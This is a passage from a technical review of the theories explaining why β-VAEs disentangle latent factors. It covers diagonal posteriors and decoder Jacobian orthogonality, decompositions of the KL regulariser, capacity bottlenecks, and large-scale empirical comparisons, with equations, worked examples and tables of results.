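The terms $-\log\sigma_j^2$ limit the encoder's total precision across coordinates. Rotating the means does not change $\sum_j \mu_j^2$, so holding the KL term fixed also fixes the product of the variances $\sigma_j^2$. The encoder can therefore reduce the noise in one coordinate only by increasing it in another.

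Rolínek and colleagues then split the squared reconstruction error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{Dec}(z) - x\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\text{Dec}(\mu) - x\|^2}_{\text{deterministic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{Dec}(z) - \text{Dec}(\mu)\|^2}_{\text{noise-induced}}$$

The deterministic part is the error that would remain if the encoder added no noise. The split is exact when the noisy reconstructions average to the reconstruction of the mean.

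For small noise $\varepsilon$, the decoder is roughly linear, so $\text{Dec}(\mu + \varepsilon) \approx \text{Dec}(\mu) + J\varepsilon$. Here $J$ is the decoder Jacobian, and its column $c_j$ lists how fast each pixel changes as coordinate $j$ moves. Because the noise is independent in each coordinate, the cross terms average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \|c_j\|^2\,\sigma_j^2$$

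From here on, $d$ is the number of active coordinates. The task is to minimize the loss this noise adds by adjusting the noise levels and the rotation of the code, with the budget and the deterministic part held fixed.

Start with the noise levels. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean, so

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2 \;\geq\; d\,\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{d}\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/d}$$

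The two sides are equal when every coordinate contributes the same amount, which happens when $\sigma_j$ is inversely proportional to $\|c_j\|$. Coordinates that change the image more should therefore have less noise. Since the budget fixes the product of the variances, the lowest possible loss depends only on the product of the column lengths, $\prod_j \|c_j\|$.

Rotating the code changes the lengths of the columns of $J$, but not the volume of the box (in two dimensions, the parallelogram) that has those columns as its edges. Hadamard's inequality states that the product of the edge lengths is at least this volume, with equality exactly when the edges are perpendicular, so a parallelogram of fixed area has the smallest product of side lengths when it is a rectangle. The loss is therefore lowest when the rotation makes the columns of $J$ orthogonal, a property called local orthogonality.

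The full theorem covers all the images together, with a shared budget. Every local minimum is a global minimum, and at every minimum the Jacobian has orthogonal columns at every image. To get this result, Rolínek and colleagues minimise the sum of the logarithms of the losses due to noise, whereas a real VAE minimises the sum of the losses themselves. They admit that this makes the argument indirect, although the result holds without the logarithm for a single image.

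The weight $\beta$ matters in practice, although it does not appear in the theorem. Rolínek and colleagues found that the orthogonalising effect was negligible when $\beta$ was too small, and that the model switched off coordinates needed to represent the factors when $\beta$ was too large.

### A worked example

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the argument with a linear decoder that turns two coordinates into three pixels:

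$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y)$$

The column for $x$ is $(4, -3, 5)$, with squared length 50, and the column for $y$ is $(1, 1, -1)$, with squared length 3. The noise therefore adds $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$ to the squared reconstruction error. If $K = \sigma_x\sigma_y$ is fixed, this sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which makes it $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3}\,K \approx 24.5K$ and $\sigma_x$ about a quarter of $\sigma_y$.

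If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, each new column is a mixture of the old ones, and the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5. The minimum loss rises to $2\sqrt{30.5 \cdot 22.5}\,K \approx 52.4K$, more than twice its previous value, although both decoders can produce exactly the same images.

| Code | Squared column lengths | Lowest cost with diagonal noise | Lowest cost with noise of any orientation |
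|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 and 3 | 24.5K | 23.2K |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 30.5 and 22.5 | 52.4K | 23.2K |
| Exactly orthogonal columns | 50.3 and 2.7 | 23.2K | 23.2K |

The original columns meet at about 109 degrees, and a further rotation of just under 5 degrees makes them perpendicular and lowers the loss to 23.2K. The last column of the table gives the lowest loss when the noise can take any orientation, where $K^2$ is the determinant of the noise's covariance matrix. This loss is the same for every code, because the noise can line up with the decoder's perpendicular directions wherever they point.

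The difference in cost between the codes comes from the very unequal effects of the two coordinates. If two perpendicular columns have lengths $a$ and $b$, rotating the code by an angle $\theta$ changes the product of the squared lengths from $a^2b^2$ to

$$a^2b^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(a^2 - b^2)^2\sin^2 2\theta$$

When $a = b$, the second term vanishes and every rotation gives the same loss. Rolínek and colleagues confirmed this with a linear β-VAE trained on points from a square embedded in three dimensions. When both factors had the same scale, the code was rotated by arbitrary angles and the average disentanglement score was 0.51. Stretching one factor by 20 percent raised the score to 0.76, and by 50 percent to 0.98.

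Position in dSprites seems hard for this theory to explain. A flat ellipse changes more pixels when it moves up than when it moves sideways, but dSprites shows every shape at 40 orientations spread around the circle. If all the images share the same two position axes, the linearised loss, averaged over these orientations, is about the same for a horizontal and vertical pair as for a diagonal pair. Yet Higgins and colleagues found that their β-VAE's position coordinates were horizontal and vertical. Something the linear approximation leaves out must favour that pair, perhaps the square range of positions or the pixel grid.

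### An exact condition for the noise

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaces the linear approximation with an identity. For a VAE with Gaussian pixels of variance $s^2$, the best Gaussian posterior for an image $x$ has a covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ that satisfies

$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[J^\top J - \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)\,H_i\Big]$$

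The left side is the posterior's precision. On the right, $I$ comes from the prior. The matrix $J^\top J$ has the squared column lengths of the decoder Jacobian on its diagonal and the dot products between different columns off the diagonal. The matrix $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of decoded pixel $i$, so the last term accounts for the decoder's curvature. This term shrinks as the reconstruction improves.

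A posterior with unrestricted covariance can satisfy this equation for any decoder. A diagonal posterior can match only the diagonal entries, so the off-diagonal entries agree only if the bracket averages to a diagonal matrix. Any mismatch raises the loss, so training can lower the loss by changing the decoder.

For a linear decoder with $\beta = 1$, one can calculate the price of the mismatch exactly. Writing $A$ for the right-hand side of the identity, it is

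$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j \log A_{jj} - \log\det A\Big)$$

nats per image. This is Hadamard's inequality again, in logarithms. In the three-pixel example, if the pixel variance is small, the original code costs about 0.06 nats and the rotated code about 0.82.

*Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar penalty for nonlinear decoders whose output has almost no noise. It finds that, in that limit, the ELBO approaches the log-probability of the image minus $\left(\sum_j \log\|c_j\| - \log|\det J|\right)$. Researchers had already proposed this penalty separately as independent mechanism analysis. Allen argues that the proof is invalid. For example, one of its inequalities assumes that $\big|\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2\big|$ cannot exceed $\|a - b\|^2$, but for the numbers 3 and 2 the first is 5 and the second is 1. The calculation for linear decoders does not depend on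 the disputed steps.

Allen's identity is exact, but it does not make the columns of every Jacobian orthogonal, because it constrains only an average over the posterior. The dot products between columns could cancel against the curvature term, so Allen must assume that each term is diagonal by itself near the mean. Allen's definition of disentanglement also requires each column's length to depend only on that column's own coordinate, which follows from the same assumption only to a first approximation. Allen suggests that this looseness may explain why VAEs disentangle so unreliably.

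By the same identity, a larger $\beta$ lowers the precision and widens each posterior, which extends the pressure towards orthogonality over more of the latent space and makes the posteriors of different images overlap more. Allen reasoned that training could start with a high $\beta$ to orient the code and then lower it to sharpen the images. On dSprites, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both good disentanglement and sharp reconstructions, while a constant value of 0.001 gave sharp reconstructions without good disentanglement.

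### In the linear case, the axes are those of PCA

Orthogonal decoder columns alone do not determine the latent axes. Suppose the data spread three times as far along one direction as along another, and a linear decoder's columns are two perpendicular unit vectors, each at 45 degrees to those directions. Each latent coordinate then mixes both directions. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, concede that the earlier theorem is incomplete because it shows that decoders tend towards orthogonality, which doesn't fully describe how the code is aligned.

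The KL regulariser supplies what is missing by favouring codes that resemble the prior. In the example, the mixed coordinates do not, because they are correlated and have variances well above 1. If the codes must be uncorrelated with unit variance, the differences in spread have to come from the decoder's columns, which can be orthogonal only if they lie along the principal directions.

Allen gives a short derivation, building on earlier work on linear VAEs. Let the columns of $P$ be the leading principal directions of the data, and let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contain the variances along them. The linear decoders that fit the data best are

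$$D = P\,(\Lambda - s^2 I)^{1/2}R$$

where $R$ is any rotation or reflection. Nothing about the fit depends on $R$. Substituting $D$ into the identity, with $\beta = 1$ and no curvature, gives

$$\Sigma = s^2\,R^\top\Lambda^{-1}R$$

If the variances in $\Lambda$ are all different, this matrix is diagonal only when $R$ just reorders the axes or flips their signs. A diagonal posterior therefore allows only the PCA axes, while a full covariance matrix allows any $R$. In Allen's simulations, linear VAEs of both kinds learned the distribution of the data, but only those with diagonal posteriors aligned their coordinates with its principal directions. The VAEs with diagonal posteriors also took noticeably longer to train.

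Zietlow and colleagues proved a related theorem for linear VAEs and concluded that the distribution of the latent noise mostly determines the alignment. In a nonlinear VAE, the noise reaches only a small region around each code, so the relevant principal directions are local and need not match the factors. Zietlow and colleagues argue that they match on the standard benchmarks because of how those images vary. If so, the success of VAEs depends on convenient datasets as much as Michlo and colleagues believe.

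### Removing the diagonal

To test the theory, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE on dSprites with $\beta = 4$ and five latent coordinates, and a version whose encoder outputs a full covariance matrix for each image. They also trained a plain autoencoder, which minimises the reconstruction loss without noise or a KL term.

They measured orthogonality with the singular value decomposition, which factors each Jacobian as $J = W S V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the latent directions that the decoder maps to perpendicular changes in the image. If those directions coincide with the coordinate axes, $V$ can only reorder the axes and flip their signs. The distance to orthogonality is how far $V$ is from the nearest such matrix, averaged over images, so lower is better. The disentanglement score is a variant of MIG that replaces mutual information with how well each coordinate predicts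 each factor.

| Model on dSprites | Noise | Disentanglement | Distance to orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Diagonal | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
| Ordinary VAE | Diagonal | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.08 ± 0.15 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | Any orientation | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 ± 0.14 |
| Plain autoencoder | None | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 ± 0.03 |
| Random decoder | – | – | 1.86 ± 0.11 |

The comparison with the full covariance matrix is the most informative. That model uses the same images, reconstruction loss and prior, and its noise can also make codes overlap. Yet it scored little better than the plain autoencoder, and its Jacobians were almost as far from orthogonal as a random decoder's. The autoencoder's failure is weaker evidence in the dispute, because codes do not overlap without noise, so Michlo and colleagues would also expect it to fail.

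The distances had the same ordering on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, neither of which has factor labels. Among repeated runs of one β-VAE on dSprites, those with lower distances to orthogonality tended to have higher disentanglement scores.

Even the best score in the table is only 0.33, with a wide spread. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) ran a newer version of the experiment with ten random seeds per model. They replaced the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that reshapes simple noise into a much more flexible distribution, and kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same. They also prove that orthogonality can identify factors under certain conditions.

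| Dataset and score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DCI disentanglement | 0.188 ± 0.097 | 0.098 ± 0.031 |
| dSprites, MIG | 0.107 ± 0.071 | 0.044 ± 0.019 |
| 3D Shapes, DCI disentanglement | 0.535 ± 0.303 | 0.184 ± 0.039 |
| 3D Shapes, MIG | 0.228 ± 0.179 | 0.062 ± 0.022 |

Three other disentanglement metrics also fell on both datasets. If the ± values are standard deviations across seeds, the DCI differences are about 2.8 standard errors on dSprites and 3.6 on 3D Shapes, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A diagonal posterior evidently makes disentanglement possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the diagonal models' scores varied widely, especially on 3D Shapes.

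A flow can bend the noise into curved shapes as well as change its orientation. Simon and colleagues point out that this flexibility should help the codes match the prior. If independence between coordinates were enough, disentanglement should have improved. Disentanglement fell even in the full-covariance experiments, which free only the orientation of the noise.

Allen compared diagonal and full posterior covariance matrices over a range of $\beta$ on dSprites, with ten latent coordinates and five runs per setting. MIG and the orthogonality of the Jacobian both broadly increased with $\beta$ when the posteriors were diagonal, but neither showed a clear trend when they were full. The benefit of a high $\beta$ in this experiment therefore depended on the form of the posterior covariance, although researchers often take that benefit as evidence that the regulariser causes disentanglement.

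On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, Allen had no complete set of factors to score against. Moving single coordinates changed recognisable features, such as the background shade or the direction of the face, more cleanly in models with diagonal posteriors than in full-covariance models. Both kinds of model reconstructed faces about equally well, but their codes were oriented differently, as expected from the rotation argument.

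If the noise and the data together determine the axes, VAEs that start from different random weights should also arrive at the same coordinates, apart from order and sign. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, used this prediction to choose models without labels. They trained 5,400 models of six types and ranked each by how closely its coordinates matched those of models with the same settings but different seeds. The ranking worked about as well as metrics that use the true factors. This result fits the theory but does not show that the diagonal posterior is the cause, because any two models that disentangle the same factors will agree, whatever caused the disentanglement.

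### Is the decoder linear enough?

Rolínek and colleagues' proof treats the decoder as linear within the range of the noise. Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla object in *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?* (2024) that this is inadequate for real VAEs. They describe the decoder near each code as a matrix $M$ followed by a nonlinear function $g$, so that $\text{Dec}(z) = g(Mz)$.

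They tested the idea by fitting a small network with one nonlinearity to the decoder around each code. They compared its errors with those of the Jacobian approximation for three types of VAE on four datasets. The nonlinear version was more accurate in all twelve comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 9 percent. For the β-VAE on dSprites, the error fell from 0.524 to 0.491. These results support the claim that decoders are not exactly linear, but they are weak evidence that the nonlinearity matters for disentanglement, because one would expect a more flexible model to fit slightly better anyway.

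The objection also leaves most of the original mechanism intact. Bhowal and colleagues prove that minimising the noise-induced error at a fixed KL term makes the columns of $M$ orthogonal, but not necessarily those of the whole decoder's Jacobian. Across their three types of VAE, those whose $M$ was closer to orthogonal had higher MIG scores.

Allen replies that splitting a function into a linear and a nonlinear part is not well defined. For any invertible matrix $A$, one can write

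$$g(Mz) = \tilde{g}(AMz), \qquad \tilde{g}(u) = g(A^{-1}u)$$

The decoder is the same, but $AM$ can have non-perpendicular columns even if those of $M$ are perpendicular. Unless one restricts $g$, the orthogonality of $M$ depends partly on how one writes the decoder. The singular value decomposition of the Jacobian avoids this ambiguity because it is unique up to order and signs if the singular values differ. Allen's identity also meets the original objection more directly, because it includes the curvature of the decoder and does not assume that the noise is small, but it requires the extra assumption about cancellation.

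Bhowal and colleagues' broader conclusion is closer to that of Michlo and colleagues. They argue that the reconstruction loss, when constrained by the KL term, contributes to disentanglement alongside the diagonal posterior. They prove that images whose posteriors overlap must be neighbours in pixel space, which resembles the locality that Burgess and colleagues described. They consider the precise alignment of the code an open question.

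### The noise acts through the reconstruction loss

With diagonal noise, rotating the means while keeping every $\sigma_j$ fixed does not change the KL term, because that term depends on the means only through $\sum_j\mu_j^2$, which a rotation preserves. Only the reconstruction loss changes. In the three-pixel example, the entire difference between 24.5K and 52.4K is reconstruction error.

The reconstruction loss also determines which directions count as perpendicular. In *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020), Kumar and Poole show that a diagonal posterior pushes the matrix $J^\top H J$ towards a diagonal form, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to the decoder's output. For Gaussian pixels with unit variance, $H = -I$, and the condition is ordinary orthogonality in pixel space. A different loss has a different $H$, which is why the blurred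 loss on XYSquares could bring the directions for moving a square right and down closer to perpendicular without changing the images.

The noise cost is also closely related to perceived distance. For squared error, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{Dec}(z) - \text{Dec}(\mu)\|^2$ is the average perceived distance between an image's clean reconstruction and its noisy ones. Michlo and colleagues consider noise large enough to confuse one dataset image with another, and Rolínek and colleagues consider small disturbances around a single image, but both measure the resulting error in the same units.

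The two conditions can hold together. Suppose one coordinate encodes the 32 x positions of dSprites at equal intervals, with a standard deviation of 1 overall. Neighbouring positions are then about 0.11 apart. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a variance of 0.01, which is small enough for the polarised regime, but the posteriors of neighbouring positions still overlap heavily.

Michlo and colleagues consider the interaction between the data and the reconstruction loss the main cause of disentanglement. The ablations show that this interaction is not enough by itself, because models with the same data and loss disentangle poorly once their noise can rotate. The blur experiment on XYSquares changed the loss, but none of the ablations did, so they cannot show that the loss has no effect on disentanglement.

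## The case for the regulariser

The oldest explanation of why VAEs disentangle credits the KL term, although removing the diagonal posterior hurt disentanglement even with that term still in the loss. When Higgins and colleagues raised β, the weight on the KL term, above 1, the codes were more disentangled than an ordinary VAE's but the reconstructions were less faithful. They suggested that the heavier penalty limits how much information a code can carry and pushes the codes towards a prior whose coordinates are independent. Later researchers developed each of these ideas into a separate theory.

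### A channel with limited capacity

Burgess and colleagues treat each latent coordinate as a noisy communication channel. The encoder sends the mean $\mu_j$, the channel adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the noisy values. The KL term, averaged over images, is an upper bound on the information the code carries, so a large β reduces the channel's capacity.

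A model with little capacity does best to encode whatever reduces the reconstruction loss most. On dSprites this should be position, because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place matches the original badly. As capacity grows, extra precision about position reduces the loss less and less, until encoding another factor, such as scale, reduces it more.

To test this, Burgess and colleagues trained a decoder on the true factors of dSprites instead of on codes from an encoder. The model scaled each factor and added noise to it, both by learned amounts, and the loss held the total KL divergence near a target capacity $C$:

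$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big] + \gamma\,\big|D_{\mathrm{KL}} - C\big|$$

The capacity $C$ rose steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the x and y positions shared all the capacity equally. Scale began to receive capacity at about 6 nats, slightly before the $\ln(32 \times 32) \approx 6.9$ nats needed to specify a position exactly. The reconstructions had the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8 nats.

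This experiment shows the order in which the factors are worth encoding, but it can't show that a VAE would separate them, because the model received them already separated. Burgess and colleagues therefore applied the same loss to real VAEs, raising $C$ gradually from zero. On a coloured version of dSprites, single coordinates controlled position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and the reconstructions were good. They judged these models by eye, without a disentanglement score.

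### Raising β is the same as weakening the reconstruction loss

The bottleneck argument gives the reconstruction loss a large role, since that loss determines which factor comes first. But one can't separate the strength of the reconstruction loss from that of the regulariser. With a Gaussian decoder, the best encoder and decoder depend on β and the pixel variance $s^2$ only through the product $\beta s^2$, so doubling $s^2$ has the same effect as doubling β. Halving the contrast of the images divides the squared error by 4, which is the same as multiplying β by 4. BCE has no variance to adjust, but dividing it by a constant is still the same as multiplying β by that constant. The equivalence fails only if the decoder learns $s^2$, because training then sets the product.

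A linear VAE encodes a principal direction only if the variance of the data along it, $\lambda$, exceeds the product $\beta s^2$. This follows from replacing $s^2$ with $\beta s^2$ in Allen's formula for the best linear decoder. The model uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\lambda/\beta s^2)$ nats for each direction it encodes. The table gives these amounts for data with variances of 16, 4 and 1 along three principal directions.

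| $\beta s^2$ | Variance 16 | Variance 4 | Variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 0.35 |

As $\beta s^2$ falls, the model starts encoding the directions one at a time, much as it did with the factors in the capacity experiment. The value of $\beta s^2$ determines how many directions are encoded, and their variances, which squared error measures in pixel space, determine the order. On XYSquares, all 189 directions have the same variance, so a linear VAE would start encoding them all together and the bottleneck would not order them.

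In *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove that, at the optimum, raising β can never increase the KL term or improve the reconstruction term. They fix the decoder's variance at 1, so β alone sets the balance between the two terms. In both a linear model whose true posterior they could calculate and simulations on synthetic images of digits, inference of the latent variables was best at a finite β. A heavier penalty is therefore not always better, even for disentanglement, which they define as statistical independence.

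Part of the dispute over which term is responsible is therefore only about how to describe the same change. If disentanglement improves when β rises from 1 to 4, one can credit a stronger regulariser or a weaker reconstruction loss, and no experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. The dispute is substantive only when someone changes the form of a term rather than just its weight. Blurring the images inside the loss, as Michlo and colleagues did, alters the relative variances of the directions, which no choice of β can do. Similarly, rescaling the reconstruction loss cannot reproduce a penalty on only one part of the KL term.

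### Splitting the KL term

Chen and colleagues divide the KL term into three parts. Let $q(z)$ be the average of the encoder's distributions over all the images, which researchers call the aggregated posterior, and let $q(z_j)$ be its distribution along coordinate $j$. For any image and code,

$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} + \sum_j \log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)}$$

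because the extra terms cancel and the prior is a product over coordinates. Averaging over images and codes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\|p(z))\big] = \underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_j)\|p(z_j))}_{\text{dimension-wise KL}}$$

The mutual information measures how much a code reveals about which image it came from, and penalising it limits how much information about the image reaches the decoder. The total correlation is zero only when the code's coordinates are independent across the dataset. The dimension-wise KL keeps the distribution of each coordinate close to the prior, regardless of the other coordinates.

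A β-VAE multiplies all three parts of the KL penalty by β. Chen and colleagues claim that it disentangles because it penalises the total correlation, and that at high β the penalty on mutual information removes useful information from the code. Their β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β. The total correlation is hard to estimate because $q(z)$ depends on every image in the dataset, so they approximate it from each training batch with a weighted formula. Kim and Mnih independently proposed an equivalent objective, FactorVAE. It estimates the total correlation with an additional network trained to distinguish real codes from codes whose coordinates have been shuffled between images.

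On dSprites and a set of rendered 3D faces, β-TCVAE reached higher MIG scores than β-VAE at large values of β. Dropping the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, which supports the view that the total correlation penalty is the useful part. In Simon and colleagues' experiment with flow posteriors, the average DCI disentanglement on dSprites was 0.253 for FactorVAE and 0.296 for β-TCVAE, against 0.188 for β-VAE. On 3D Shapes, the scores were 0.676 and 0.654, against 0.535. If their ± values are standard deviations, β-TCVAE's lead over β-VAE is about 2.6 standard errors on dSprites but less than one on 3D Shapes. The extra penalty seems to help. It raised scores slightly more than the diagonal posterior did on dSprites, but much less on 3D Shapes.

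Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) combine the two regulariser explanations in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*. They use Burgess and colleagues' capacity target to control how much information passes through the code, and a separate total correlation penalty to control how the coordinates share it. They report a better overall balance between disentanglement and reconstruction than five other VAEs achieved on seven image and tabular datasets. They also argue that a large β suits images, which contain a lot of redundancy, but can discard too much of a table's contents.

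### The standard prior favours no axes

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, split the weighted KL term differently:

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\|p(z)) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\|f_\beta(z)) - (\beta - 1)\,H(q(z|x)) + \text{constant}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and $f_\beta$ is the prior raised to the power β and rescaled to be a probability distribution. For a standard Gaussian prior, $f_\beta$ is a Gaussian with variance $1/\beta$, so it only shrinks the code. The entropy term rewards noisier encodings, which makes the codes of different images overlap more. Mathieu and colleagues argue that β mainly controls this overlap. Too much overlap leaves the code with almost no information about the image. Neither effect depends on the direction of the axes, and Mathieu and colleagues prove that Rolínek and colleagues' result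 about rotations holds for every β.

This is consistent with the total correlation argument. Rotating a code can make independent coordinates dependent, which raises the total correlation, but the dimension-wise KL falls by the same amount. Suppose an object's positions are spread evenly over a square, the code is a copy of the position scaled to unit variance, and the noise is negligible and equal in both coordinates. Rotation does not change the mutual information, and the other two parts, in nats, are as follows.

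| Latent axes | Total correlation | Dimension-wise KL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical | 0 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| Diagonal | 0.307 | 0.046 | 0.353 |

Along the diagonals, the coordinates are dependent, but each one has a distribution closer to a Gaussian. A β-VAE gives equal weight to total correlation and to each coordinate's divergence from the Gaussian prior, so the differences cancel. β-TCVAE gives total correlation more weight, and with $\beta = 6$ its penalty is $5 \times 0.307 \approx 1.5$ nats lower for the horizontal and vertical axes than for the diagonals. The regulariser can therefore align the axes by itself, but only in models that penalise total correlation more heavily than the rest of the KL term. Even in those models, the advantage vanishes if the encoder stretches the positions until each coordinate is exactly Gaussian. The regulariser also cannot explain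 why Higgins and colleagues found horizontal and vertical axes in a β-VAE.

Mathieu and colleagues also tested their theorem on dSprites, training 100 networks for each setting. With the standard prior, raising β did not improve scores on Kim and Mnih's metric. Allen found that MIG broadly rose with β when the posterior was diagonal, so the effect may depend on the metric or on the range of β. Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that, with a diagonal posterior, β can act indirectly by strengthening the preference that Rolínek and colleagues identified.

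Two changes to the prior improved the disentanglement scores. The first was to use a Gaussian with a different variance in each coordinate. This improvement is puzzling, because a VAE can undo the change by rescaling each coordinate in the encoder and decoder, which leaves the KL term unchanged. The benefit presumably came from the course of training rather than from the objective. The second was to use a product of Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. This is a better test, because the product is not rotationally symmetric however it is rescaled. Disentanglement improved as the tails grew heavier, with only a small loss in reconstruction, until very heavy tails lowered the score again. The form of the prior can therefore matter, but the usual prior is the only form that does not help to align the representation with the axes.

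### The same pressure in normalizing flows

Simon and colleagues object to the total correlation explanation by pointing to normalizing flows. Used as a complete model and not just as a posterior, this kind of invertible network turns each data point into a code of the same size, $z = h(x)$. Because nothing is lost, one can calculate the probability of a data point exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right|$$

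Training maximises this probability, which is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the distribution of the data and that of the model. An invertible map preserves KL divergences, so the quantity that training minimises is also

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\|p(z)) = \text{total correlation} + \text{dimension-wise KL}$$

A flow with a Gaussian prior therefore has the same pressure towards independent coordinates as an ordinary VAE, but standard flows do not generally disentangle.

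Simon and colleagues showed this on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Their ordinary flows matched the data distribution well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Penalising decoder columns that were not perpendicular greatly improved recovery, often to nearly perfect levels. They trained 720 models, with 30 runs for each configuration.

These results show that a total correlation term is not enough for disentanglement. They are less decisive about β-TCVAE, because a flow weights the total correlation and the dimension-wise KL equally, so their effects can cancel. Flows also lack the noise and the bottleneck of a VAE, either of which might have helped. The researchers generated the data using mappings with perpendicular columns, which suited the penalty they added. Their experiment with a flow posterior in a β-VAE is a closer comparison because it kept the regulariser,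 and disentanglement still fell.

### Loosening the independence, or dropping the prior

Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, found that relaxing independence between latent coordinates could help, which is evidence against the view that this independence is what matters. Their β-STCVAE sorts the coordinates into groups of equal size and penalises dependence between groups but not within them. With one coordinate per group, it is identical to β-TCVAE. It changes only this part of the regulariser and keeps the usual VAE encoder, decoder and reconstruction loss.

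They trained more than 100,000 models on five datasets, varying the group size, the number of coordinates and the size of the networks. The group size that gave the best ELBO first fell and then rose as the networks grew. On 3D Shapes and Cars3D, β-STCVAE had higher MIG scores than β-TCVAE and several other VAEs. Some factors would plausibly benefit from grouped coordinates, since a circular factor such as rotation needs two coordinates that are not independent. But in some of the comparisons β-STCVAE had 16 coordinates in 8 pairs while the other models had 8 single coordinates, so part of the advantage may come from the larger code.

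*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the Gaussian prior term. Its model works on sound, mainly speech. A signal-processing step splits each recording into frequency bands, and the encoder gives each band its own group of latent coordinates. A contrastive loss, which compares codes with one another, pushes the bands' codes apart while keeping them related to the code for the whole signal.

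The model still disentangled with $\beta = 0$. On recordings of emotional speech, a version without the prior term scored 0.237 on DCI disentanglement, compared with 0.075 for a β-VAE. On another speech dataset, setting β to 0, 0.1 or 1 made little difference to the scores.

This model differs greatly from an ordinary VAE. It has no decoder, so it lacks the usual reconstruction loss, and in these tests it also had no prior. The separation comes from the frequency bands. When Ziogas and colleagues generated signals whose factors affected the whole spectrum, the groups of coordinates no longer specialised in particular factors. A Gaussian prior is evidently unnecessary if something else already separates the factors in the data. An ordinary VAE has no such separation built in, and when Rolínek and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on dSprites, without noise or a KL term, it disentangled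 very little.

### How much the choice of regulariser matters

Locatello and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of regularisers on standard image datasets. They tested six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, Burgess and colleagues' model with rising capacity, and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between coordinates directly. They trained each method at six regularisation strengths, fixed in advance, with 50 random seeds per strength on each of eight datasets, for a total of 14,400 models. All the models used the same convolutional architecture, optimiser and number of latent coordinates.

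The six methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores, which is not negligible but is less than the share due to the random seed. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

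Locatello and colleagues also found no general rule for choosing the regularisation strength. In one test, they picked the method and strength that scored best on one dataset, then compared that choice with a randomly selected model on a new seed. The chosen setting did at least as well 81.9 percent of the time on the same dataset and metric, 59.6 percent on a different dataset, and 52.7 percent when both the dataset and metric changed, which is barely better than choosing at random. Advice to raise β therefore does not transfer reliably from one dataset to another.

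The study also casts doubt on total correlation as the explanation. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger regularisation reduced the total correlation of the sampled codes, as intended, but increased that of the means, which serve as the representation. One likely reason is that the means of switched-off coordinates still vary slightly together. Noise hides this dependence in the samples, but it can still raise the total correlation of the means, because total correlation doesn't depend on the size of the variations.

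Every method kept a KL term, so these results compare regularisers but don't test whether a VAE needs one. Every model also had a diagonal posterior and a pixel-wise loss, so the 41 percent due to the seed measures how unreliable disentanglement is even when all three proposed causes are present.

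## Do latent distances track factor distances?

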